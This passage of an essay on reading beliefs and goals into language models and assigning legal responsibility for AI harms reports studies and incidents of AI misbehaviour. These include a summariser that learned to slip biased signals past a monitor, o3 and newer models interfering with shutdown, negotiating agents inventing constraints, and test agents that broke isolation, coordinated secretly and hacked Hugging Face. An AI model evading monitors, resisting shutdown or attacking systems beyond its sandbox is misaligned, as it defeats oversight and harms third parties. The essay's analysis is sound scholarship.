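Other experiments found milder versions of the same gap. When models could look up answers to trivia questions with a search tool that was always right, low confidence made them only moderately more likely to search, and for some models confidence and searching were almost unrelated. When a user told a model that its answer was wrong, it sometimes dropped a high-confidence answer and kept a low-confidence one. GPT-4o was among the most consistent models in that test but did badly at betting, so consistency doesn't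 seem to be a single trait. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty but kept answering when a heavy penalty for errors made it better to decline.

These results count against equating a model's beliefs with the confidence it reports, but less clearly against attributing beliefs to it at all. Pal and colleagues asked for each bet under two rules for valuing money, and the directions of a model's bets under the two rules correlated at around 90 per cent. The bets followed a pattern, though not the one the stated confidences would have produced. An observer would predict the next bet better from the earlier bets than from the model's stated confidence.

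Smolin and Wilder build this possibility into their method by treating every answer, including a stated probability, as a noisy sign of the belief. Their constraints come from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, in which Yamin and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions an agent's choices must meet if it approximately maximises expected benefit. In particular, the more strongly the agent believes the patient is ill, the more likely it must be to choose an action that helps only if he is ill. A model can meet that condition and still state the wrong probabilities for its beliefs, like a person who says she is "ninety per cent sure" of everything she would bet a little on.

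The two studies also tested different models on different tasks. Pal and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and their task included a market price that might have interfered with the models' answers. Smolin and Wilder included newer models and showed no price. Without the newer models' results on Pal and colleagues' task, nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from improved models and how much from the task.

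### Beliefs that break the rules of probability

A stricter test is whether a model's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. If someone gives a 60 per cent chance to one outcome and 50 per cent to another, and exactly one of them must happen, a bookmaker can sell her a one-dollar contract on each for $1.10 in total, and she will get back only one dollar whatever happens. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for such guaranteed losses, known as Dutch books, in models' forecasts of political, economic and other events. They asked related questions either in separate chats, which tests whether one coherent set of beliefs could lie behind all of a model's answers, or together in one chat, which tests the weaker claim that the model stays coherent within a conversation.

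The same study tested whether models revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives, and found that they generally didn't. They did far better when they could reason in writing and run code, and even closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. A model can still hold the resulting belief even though the code did the calculation, just as a person who works out the odds on a calculator still believes the result. An observer needs to predict what the model does with that result.

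Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* that departing from Bayes' rule doesn't always make a language model's answers worse. Models made nearly Bayesian updates when evidence was presented in some ways, but with other presentations they seemed to use a learned rule of thumb, which often did better at the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong, so applying Bayes' rule to them correctly gives poor answers.

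A made-up medical case shows how this could happen. A model gives a patient a 10 per cent chance of a disease, and says that a test comes out positive for 90 per cent of people who have it and 10 per cent of people who don't. After a positive result, Bayes' rule gives

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 per cent

The model instead answers 30 per cent. If the test comes out positive for 23 per cent of healthy people, 30 per cent is right. We would predict the model's advice well by taking this answer as its belief, but badly by deriving its belief from its separate statements about the test. Dennett's rules require a special explanation whenever a believer goes wrong, and here the mistake is in what the model says about the test rather than in its conclusion.

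Larger and more capable models seem to update their beliefs more coherently by this standard too. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found evidence for this in models that had been through only the initial training on text.

### Liars, actors and the misinformed

All these tests assume that a model treats the situation in its prompt as real. Smith and colleagues show how easily this assumption fails, using an example from MASK, a benchmark for measuring whether models lie. One prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. The President asks whether everything is secure after an incident that only the agent knows about. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a reply that reads like fiction, describing its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins before assuring him that everything was secure.

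Under MASK, the reply would count as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was talking to a president. When they showed it similar prompts and asked who had probably written them, it very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. Telling a model that it could stop role-playing almost always led it to do so and describe itself as Gemini again.

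A different prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and the researchers found it very hard to get it to say anything else without strong evidence or prompts that verged on an attack. Asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what it believed about itself, in which case the false claim was an honest mistake.

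A language model may make a false statement because it is lying, playing a role or misinformed. These explanations cite different beliefs and predict different responses when someone offers evidence or says the role-play is over. Intentional vocabulary is useful here because "the output was false" doesn't distinguish the cases. But beliefs and goals are harder to attribute to models than to people, since one sentence can change a model's role more easily than a person's view of who they are. Smith and colleagues add that questioning is least reliable when a model is lying, which is when it matters most, because the model may keep up the lie.

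Murray Shanahan and co-authors proposed in 2023 that people should think of a chatbot as playing a character, so that they can talk about the character's beliefs without attributing them to the underlying model. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says that it has thought of an object and answers yes or no to each question. If the user regenerates its final reply several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, because it never settled on one.

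*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) used the game to test whether models keep the same unstated target from turn to turn, and found that they struggled to do so. The test separates this drift from self-contradiction, because a model's answers can stay consistent with one another while its target changes. An observer who explained the answers by saying "it is thinking of a cat" would be attributing a belief that fits every earlier answer but fails to predict the last one. The problem arises only when the model has not written down its choice, so a user can avoid it by asking the model to name its object in the text before the game begins.

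### Weights, conversation or character

If two users give a model different evidence about the same patient, it may tell one user that the patient is probably ill and the other that he is probably well. Whether the model has contradicted itself depends on whether both answers came from a single believer or from two believers with different evidence. Philosophers have therefore asked what holds a language model's beliefs. Smolin and Wilder cite David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin's *Where is the mind?* (2026) and Goldstein and Lederman among the work that distinguishes the main candidates. The believer might be the trained weights, which all users share. It might also be an instance, meaning the weights together with the text of one conversation, or something in between, such as the model while it plays a particular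 persona.

Smolin and Wilder tested part of this question with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in a domain, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about, for example, whether a player was a werewolf, without asking it to give a number. They then continued from the end of each piece five separate times, asking for a probability each time, which produced 750 answers per model and domain. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, which shouldn't happen if belief belonged to the weights alone.

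They then asked all 16 questions after each of a larger set of reasoning texts. Answers after one text usually helped to predict answers after another text about the same case, so the instances had a good deal in common. Answers after the same text generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better.

Both levels are therefore useful, for different predictions. A model's answers in other conversations can be relied on to predict whether it will treat diabetes as a risk factor for kidney disease, but what it has already written about a particular patient is a better guide to what it will recommend for him. If a bank opens a new conversation to ask why a model refused an applicant yesterday, the same model answers, but without the text of the earlier conversation unless the bank supplies it.

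The experiment covered only two models, neither among the strongest, and didn't vary the persona. The Qwen case suggests that a persona can have some beliefs of its own, such as beliefs about who it is, while presumably not changing what the model has learned about kidneys.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They consider two replies. The first is that each session is a separate agent, so the instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another instance is writing. The branching experiment gives this reply some support, since answers that followed the same reasoning text generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different ones. The second reply is that all sessions share a single stable goal, such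 as pleasing the user, and the outputs vary because the model doesn't always say what it believes. This reply needs independent evidence of what would please a given user. Without it, any output can count as an attempt to please, and the goal doesn't help predict what the model will do.

### What does a language model want?

Goals are harder to attribute than beliefs. Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which an observer who knows two can guess the third. With animals, an observer can usually assume the desires, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, and infer the beliefs from the animal's actions. Nobody has a comparable list for language models. Saying that a model wants to reduce its training error is no more helpful than saying that a fox wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Smolin and Wilder avoided this difficulty by writing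 the payoffs into their prompts, which specified the desire.

Smith and colleagues describe a loan case in which the model's desire is unknown. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second instance of the model, which made the decision. The training rewarded favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been trying to get a hidden message past the monitor. Or it may only have learned a habit of writing harshly about certain people, as a dog may learn to whine at the door to get into the garden without thinking about what its owner believes. Smith and colleagues expect habit to be the better explanation because the training task was so narrow, but they say that only further tests could distinguish the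 two. One such test would be to tell the model that the monitor was gone. The model should then stop using the critical language if it was a way to evade the monitor, but continue if it was a habit.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns experiments in 2025 by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. Palisade gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it wasn't instructed to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it was. Many people took the interference as a sign of self-preservation.

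Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested a more mundane explanation. The model had been told to complete the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from completing them, without being told which mattered more. When they reworded the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped interfering with it.

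The rewording separates the two explanations because it changes what the task requires without changing any reason a model might have for wanting to keep running. If a model had a strong desire to survive, it should still have interfered sometimes under the new wording. The experiment doesn't rule out a weak desire that gives way to any clear order, because a model with that desire would also have stopped interfering once the ambiguity was removed. The result also doesn't extend to every model. In a later paper, Palisade reported that several newer models sometimes interfered despite explicit instructions not to, in some cases as often as 97 per cent of the time, and that the rate depended heavily on how and where the prompt presented the instruction.

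"It wanted to finish the task" is just as much an intentional explanation as "it wanted to survive". Rajamanoharan and Nanda showed that people had cited the wrong goal, not that citing goals was wrong. They did this the way an experimenter would test whether a mouse wants cheese or only something yellow. There is also a design explanation, that developers reward such models for completing tasks during training, and it makes much the same prediction. The advantage of the intentional explanation is that a user can work out from it what to change in the prompt.

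In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and co-authors, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compare studies of "scheming" by AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They think the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing, and they warn against repeating these mistakes. The chimpanzee Nim seemed to form sentences in sign language, until recordings showed how often he was repeating signs his trainers had just made. A prompt can cue a language model in the same way, which is why rewording one instruction gave better evidence than many striking transcripts. The paper criticises the methods of the scheming studies but leaves open whether some model does pursue hidden goals.

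### Philosophers on the minds of chatbots

Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a mind needs both internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have the first. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A separate classifier could then read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Someone like Fodor, who thinks beliefs are structures inside the believer, should take this result more seriously than any number of successful predictions of the model's behaviour.

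Goldstein and Levinstein judge the evidence on dispositions to act inconclusive. Coding agents, which write and test software over many steps, seem to call for intentional explanation. Such an agent keeps track of the state of the code, works toward what the user asked for, and revises its plan when a test fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that the user sets the agent's goals, each session starts afresh, and the agent's tendencies come from a mix of training stages and prompts with no clear order of priority.

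Of these considerations, the patchwork of sources of behaviour is the real difficulty. When the sources conflict, an observer who doesn't know which will prevail can't predict what the agent will do, as happened in the shutdown experiments. The other considerations matter less. People can predict a lawyer's behaviour from her goals even though her client sets many of them, and a man who will remember nothing tomorrow still has beliefs today.

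According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue directly that language models have beliefs and desires because the models can answer questions and make suggestions. Cappelen and Dever contrast today's models with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot whose appearance of understanding soon wore off in conversation. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) object that today's models can also become less accurate in long conversations. They add that a more consistent performance might only strengthen the illusion that ELIZA created.

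The second objection is fair against an argument based on how a conversation feels to the user, but it has less force against a test like Smolin and Wilder's, which doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. ELIZA rephrased its users' sentences, and attributing to it some degree of belief about a patient's kidneys would not have predicted its replies to 16 prompts. An interpretationist can say that this kind of predictive success is what separates having beliefs from seeming to have them. As Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a critic who thinks belief requires something more, such as consciousness or a body, will accept the predictions but deny that the model has beliefs.

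Dennett's theory makes it easiest to credit chatbots with beliefs, but he warned people about them in his last years. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, he argued that companies should not be allowed to pass off machines as human beings. He observed that people find it almost impossible not to take the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly. This is consistent with his earlier view, because a user can predict a chatbot's next answer quite well by taking that stance and still be misled into assuming that the chatbot has a person's loyalties or anything to lose.

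That gap has led the philosophers Anna Strasser and Michael Wilby to propose an "AI stance" for dealings with machines that fit neither the design stance nor the intentional stance comfortably. Gemini's reply to the President shows the idea's appeal. To predict the reply, an observer has to know how the prompt describes the documents, as she would with a human guard. She also has to know that developers trained the model to go along with the scenarios it receives, which she wouldn't assume of a guard. But Dennett already allowed one person to switch between stances as needed. To justify a new stance, its supporters would have to find behaviour that people can predict with it but can't predict from the prompt and the model's training together.

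## Who is responsible when the machine has no clear intentions

Someone who treats a chatbot as an agent may predict its behaviour well and still not know whom to blame when it gives harmful advice. People usually assign blame by asking what someone meant, knew or should have noticed. When a machine causes harm, they can ask this about the machine, its makers or whoever deployed it, and their choice depends partly on how they explain the machine's behaviour.

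### Four meanings of "responsible"

A person is causally responsible for a harm if something she did helped bring it about. She is blameworthy if she also acted wrongly and has no good excuse. She is legally liable if a court can make her pay for the harm or punish her for it, and accountable if other people are entitled to an explanation from her.

Causal responsibility, blame, legal liability and the duty to explain often fall on different people. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application from a woman who would have repaid, partly because she had moved house, and she loses the flat she was buying. The clerk who recorded her new address helped to cause the refusal but did nothing wrong. A manager who had read and ignored a warning that the model penalised people who move is blameworthy. If the refusal broke the law, a court could hold the bank liable. The loan officer who handles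 her complaint owes her an explanation, although he didn't help build the model. The model is one of the causes, but it can't pay damages or answer questions at a hearing, and few people would say it deserves blame.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. He held that we can fairly blame someone for what a machine does only if she could foresee its behaviour and had some control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition, and so does an operator who ignores the manual. But a machine that keeps learning in use may come to follow rules that neither the maker nor the operator has seen. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept that its usual ideas of responsibility won't cover everything they do.

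Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to a weapon that picks its own targets and kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and neither they nor the officer who sent the weapon into battle chose the target. Punishing the weapon makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it, and he concluded from this gap in responsibility that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

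Both arguments depend on how much a person must foresee before she deserves blame. Suppose the bank tests its model on 10,000 old applications for which it knows the right answer, and finds 50 wrongful refusals. It can then expect about 5,000 among the next million applicants, though it can't say which applicants they will be. A manager who releases the model accepts that number, so she can't excuse a particular wrongful refusal by saying that nobody could have predicted it. The argument for a responsibility gap is more convincing when no reasonable test would have revealed that kind of failure.

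In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) raises a related objection about the law of civil wrongs. She argues that calling AI "autonomous" and "unpredictable" misleads people assessing whether existing liability rules are adequate. In her view, the main difficulty is that so many people are involved between the human conduct and the harm. Matthias's problem is that no one may be responsible, whereas a harm with forty contributors may have too many responsible people, and the applicant still has trouble finding out which of them to complain about.

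### Control over the design

Günther and Kasirzadeh reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Matthias. They defend a double standard of transparency partly by claiming that control over an algorithm's design makes people more responsible for what it does.

The argument is easiest to accept for software whose rules somebody wrote, such as the system on the Boeing 737 MAX. The developers of a trained network control the examples, the measure of error, the tests and the decision to release it, but they don't choose what each inner unit computes. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that nobody can access the "reasons" of a proper black box, which suggests that its makers have limited control over it. They could answer that using an opaque model is also a choice. For example, a bank that could have used an equally accurate readable model can't excuse itself by saying that it couldn't read the one it bought.

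Control is only part of the reason people might be more responsible for algorithms than for employees. A bank also has a good deal of control over its loan officers, since it trains them, writes their instructions and can dismiss them. But if an officer refuses an applicant out of spite, much of the blame is his. A model can't be blamed, so any blame has to go to the people who built it, bought it or failed to check it, even if they had no more control over it than a bank has over its officers.

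The last step of the argument is weaker, because greater responsibility for a machine doesn't always require greater transparency about its workings. The bank might meet its responsibility by testing the model on altered applications, having a person review every refusal, or compensating people it wrongly turned away. Günther and Kasirzadeh need the further claim that inspecting the design is the best way to prevent the harm. That was true of the aircraft but may not be true of a network if an inspector can learn very little from its weights.

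### Saying that the system decided

Different explanations of the same facts can put the blame on different people. A bank might explain why it refused someone a loan by saying "The system considered her a poor risk", which doesn't mention anyone at the bank. If it instead said "We trained the model on loans whose reminders went to old addresses, and we refuse everyone it scores above 20 per cent", it would be describing the same refusal but identifying two decisions that people made.

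Rubel, Castro and Pham argue in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* that using a machine to hide one's part in a decision can be a distinct moral wrong. A person launders her agency when she uses a technology to take some action and lets it keep others from demanding that she account for bad results. To do this, she must give the machine a causal role, present its actions as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or expertise, and so obscure her own part in something for which she is morally responsible.

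Rubel and colleagues discuss a Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis*, in which the sentencing court was given a commercial risk score. They imagine a variation in which the judge deliberates properly but writes only that the court agrees with the score. The sentence might be right, and the judge would have done the main part of the job. But the prisoner could not tell how much the judge contributed to the sentence, and nobody would have given him an adequate account of it. Laundering is therefore mainly a failure of accountability, and someone can commit it without being to blame for the outcome.

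Both design explanations and intentional explanations can either hide or identify the people responsible for a decision. A bank that blames "patterns in the data" gives a design explanation that cites the training but doesn't mention who collected the data or chose the labels. An intentional explanation can name the right people, as when someone says that the bank wanted quick decisions and believed that nobody would check them. An applicant can judge whether an explanation hides responsibility by looking for the human choices it leaves out.

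### Does the description change whom people blame?

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some rode in a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and some rode in the same self-driving car given a name, a gender and a human voice. In each ride, another driver caused an accident. People blamed the self-driving car more than the ordinary one, but they blamed it less when it had the name and voice. Making a machine seem more like a person may therefore lead people to blame it less, at least when it has done nothing wrong.

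In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine, Rand and Rahwan (2020) changed only the wording, describing an art-making system to some people as a tool and to others as an agent. The wording affected how humanlike the system seemed and how people divided credit and responsibility among the humans involved. This experiment is closer to what happens when a bank says that "the system decided". However, people may divide credit for a painting differently from blame for an injury, and neither experiment tested whether such wording helps a company that was at fault.

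### Looking for an intention in court

Much of the law makes liability depend on what somebody intended, especially where the penalties are severe. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that tests of intent fail for black-box programs. On his account, programs have no intentions, so courts ask what the designer or user intended. They can often infer this from what the program does. For example, if a program's instructions serve to break into computers, its author probably wanted to do that.

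His main example of a test that still worked is the conviction of the trader Michael Coscia for spoofing, placing orders one plans to cancel in order to move the price. Coscia's software did this within fractions of a second. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and help to "pump" the market, and that he himself had designed the large orders to be cancelled before anyone could fill them. The court could connect the software's behaviour to Coscia's wishes because a human programmer had turned those wishes into rules.

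Suppose instead that a firm trains a network on market data and rewards it for profit. The network learns that placing and cancelling large orders is profitable. Nobody asked for decoy orders, no programmer can testify to writing code for them, and the firm can truthfully say it wanted only profit. Prosecutors would have the same pattern of trades as in Coscia's case but no evidence that anyone intended it.

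Bathaee describes two further ways in which opacity can undermine legal tests. Some tests require a court to examine the grounds for a decision, such as whether a company had a genuine business reason for conduct that hurt its competitors, which the court cannot do if nobody can find those grounds. Other tests determine who may bring a claim. If people must show discriminatory intent before a court will hear them, a public agency that relies on an opaque model may never have to defend its decisions.

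How badly the tests fail depends on how opaque the system is. Bathaee describes two idealised types. People can probe a weak black box and roughly rank the factors that affect its output, but they can't do even that with a strong one. Strong black boxes must be rare among systems that an investigator can run, since methods such as LIME need only inputs and outputs. But discovering that the network responds to its own cancelled orders wouldn't show what the firm had wanted. The discovery would matter more afterwards, because if the firm knew of it and left the network running, a court could judge the firm by that knowledge.

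Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. When a person makes the decision and AI only assists, courts can mostly apply their present tests. When a system acts by itself, liability should depend on how transparent it is, what limits its creators or users put on it and how closely they watched it. He rejects strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm even after taking every care. Its purpose is to encourage precautions and insurance, and he thinks people can't take precautions against effects they can't foresee. This argument is less persuasive for errors that occur at a steady rate. An insurer can set a premium if it expects the bank to wrongly refuse about 5,000 applicants, even without knowing which ones. It would struggle to do so for a failure that had never happened.

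### Standards that don't depend on intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) accept that AI programs lack intentions but think courts can assign responsibility without them. Courts already have two ways of judging people whose thoughts they can't know. They sometimes ascribe an intention, treating someone who knew that an injury was almost certain as if they had intended it. At other times they apply an objective standard and ask whether the person acted as a reasonable person would have, whatever they were thinking.

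Ayres and Balkin argue that where the law requires an intention, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, they think courts should instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of people who manage other people's money, the same higher standard should apply to those who give the job to a program. In general, they argue, nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

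Ayres and Balkin argue that the law examines a person's state of mind mainly to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant had some understanding that his messages were threatening, because people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of prosecution. A program doesn't censor itself out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

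Ayres and Balkin consider a case in which someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes and it invents some. They compare the model to a defective product. Courts can't sensibly ask whether it knew that the list was false, and they shouldn't compare it to a careless journalist, since it doesn't investigate anything before it answers. Its designers should choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test the model, update it and warn its users. A person who publishes the list has a separate duty to check it. Ayres and Balkin mention a similar lawsuit by the American broadcaster Mark Walters. A Georgia court ruled against him in 2025, partly because he hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent. An objective standard can therefore leave an injured person without compensation if the developer was careful enough.

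Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, object that Ayres and Balkin take the question of machine minds too seriously. They cite the pair as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI can't have intentions because it lacks mental states, so a human must always be responsible. According to Gervais and Nay, intent in law has never depended only on a person's mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to take him seriously. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew and intended. Judges could therefore treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether it has a mind.

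The two positions overlap. Ayres and Balkin also want courts to ascribe intentions to programs where necessary, and Gervais and Nay also hold human principals responsible for the consequences and refuse to punish machines. They differ more over evidence, because Gervais and Nay would count the system's own pattern of behaviour as evidence for treating its conduct as intentional. They report two experiments to show that such a pattern exists.

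In one experiment, an AI agent had to build working server software while the researchers' set-up introduced faults such as missing components and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the other experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and always reached agreement. While negotiating, they invented budget limits and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions.

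The first result is weak evidence of intention because the goal was in the agent's instructions throughout and the researchers didn't compare the intentional description with a rival. Orseau and colleagues did make that comparison for their triangle. An AI coding tool, Claude Code, designed, ran and provisionally evaluated both experiments with little human direction, so other researchers should repeat them before a court relies on the results.

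But the second result is useful even if the agents intended nothing. Gervais and Nay argue that someone who knows that such agents bluff, and still sends one to negotiate without safeguards, is consciously taking a risk. In US criminal law, consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk is recklessness. They add that a company that refuses to test an opaque system might not escape responsibility by pleading ignorance, because courts can treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as having it. So intentional explanations of machines can help establish what people knew, a question Bathaee feared courts could no longer answer.

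A more troubling objection to Ayres and Balkin's argument from liberty is that the person who runs a program can be frightened into silence, even if the program can't. A small newspaper that uses a language model to help draft articles about politicians might drop true stories if carelessness, rather than knowing falsehood, were enough to lose it a lawsuit. Ayres and Balkin reply to a similar worry about readers, and with some qualifications they keep the ordinary rules for people who publish what a model writes. Their approach is hardest to apply when the program publishes by itself, because there may then be no human decision for the ordinary rules to cover.

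Objective standards also have to apply to someone. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan observes that companies, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but always with human officeholders whom courts could find, question and replace. AI agents can act in the world without legal personality, and sometimes without an identifiable human who is responsible for them.

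### Two rulings and a statute

In *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's judges had to identify the state of mind relevant to a contract that two programs had made. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by algorithm. In 2017, an error in Quoine's software stopped it from receiving outside market prices. B2C2's program then used a fallback price that its programmer had set for such cases, and it sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms stated that filled orders were irreversible, so it argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake.

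Under Singapore law, one party's mistake makes a contract void only if the other party actually knew about it. If the other party only ought to have known, a court may set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably. Neither trader knew about these contracts until the programs had made them. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) nevertheless thought that judges could adapt the existing law. According to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), the majority asked whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that nobody would ever accept the program's offer except by mistake. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, he must also have acted to take advantage of that mistake.

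The trial court had considered only what the programmer was thinking when he wrote the software. WongPartnership notes that the appeal judges extended the period up to the moment of the contract. A programmer who discovers a year later that his program profits only from other people's errors therefore can't defend himself by saying that he didn't know at the start. B2C2's programmer had no such knowledge at any stage, so Quoine lost by four judges to one. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, gave more weight to how a reasonable trader who learned of such prices would have viewed them.

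The decision stands because it came from Singapore's highest court. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021) notes that the court upheld only part of the trial decision, including the finding of breach of contract.

It is unclear how widely the test applies. The judges described both programs as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. A trained network can be deterministic too, if nobody changes its weights and it makes no random choices. It mattered more that B2C2's programmer had chosen the fallback price and could say why. If a network had learned its own prices, its developers might never have thought about the price that caused the dispute. A court applying the test would then find no relevant knowledge, however unfair the trade was.

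A Canadian tribunal had an easier task in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It didn't need to know what the chatbot believed or why it gave that answer. The case closely fits Ayres and Balkin's approach, but it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts.

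California has since banned one version of Air Canada's defence. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

A developer in California can therefore no longer argue that the machine acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* predicts that AI developers will argue this when the harm happened in a new, complex or obscure way, and contends that accepting the argument would assign responsibility wrongly. This is plausible if courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than exactly how it happened. For example, an airline can foresee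 that its chatbot will sometimes misstate a policy without foreseeing which one or why.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. After an independent investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

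METR explained the attack partly by the agents' apparent motive, which was mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI could have removed the temptation to steal the answers by keeping them somewhere else, but that wouldn't have helped if the agents wanted to understand the scorer. In that case, the testers should have explained the scoring or watched for agents that began to investigate it. Researchers could test METR's explanation in a sealed copy of the test. If it is right, agents that already know how the scorer works should lose interest in attacking anyone to find out. But a motive that all the agents shared wouldn't explain why about 500 of them stayed out of the attack.

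OpenAI's technical report on the incident, also from August, describes how the company had set up the test, which can be used to give a design explanation. The test's purpose explains why the agents were attacking computers at all, but to explain why they attacked a real company, one must also cite the failure of the isolation. On this explanation, responsibility lies with the people who built and approved the test environment. They should have made sure that agents told to attack could reach only their assigned targets, whatever the agents' intentions turned out to be.

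An explanation based on training would point to yet other people. If developers had rewarded earlier versions of the agents for high scores, the agents' interest in the scorer would be no more surprising than the racing boat's interest in its targets, and the people who chose the rewards should have checked for it before the test. These explanations are compatible, and each identifies something that somebody could have done differently. The motive METR attributed to the agents would shift responsibility away from OpenAI only if someone offered it as the sole explanation, as though the agents had chosen to be in the test.

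A prosecutor who had to prove intention would face Bathaee's problem. The main US computer crime statute, for instance, punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. If nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, the prosecutor couldn't rely on the agents' motive instead, because the agents aren't people whom a court could punish. Under an objective standard, the court would ask whether a careful company would have run that test with that degree of isolation. OpenAI might not have foreseen the message board, but anyone who tests hacking agents can foresee that they may attack something outside the test.

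The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. For those four days, the public knew about the harm but nobody could name the company responsible, which is the situation that worries Rajagopalan. Hugging Face needed records that linked the agents to the company running them, and only OpenAI could have kept those. Neither the agents' motive nor a standard of reasonable care would have helped Hugging Face at that point.

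## What explanation people are owed

Hugging Face first had to find out whom to ask, but the woman who was buying a flat already knows that her bank turned down her loan application. Her question is what the bank has to tell her, and that depends on what she wants to do with the explanation and who else will use it.

### One refusal explained three ways

The bank's model put her chance of default at 35 per cent, and the bank refuses anyone above 20 per cent. She had missed two payments in the past year and had also moved house. The bank could explain the refusal to her in at least three ways.

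It could give a reason attributed to the model, as the loan officer did in blaming her missed payments.

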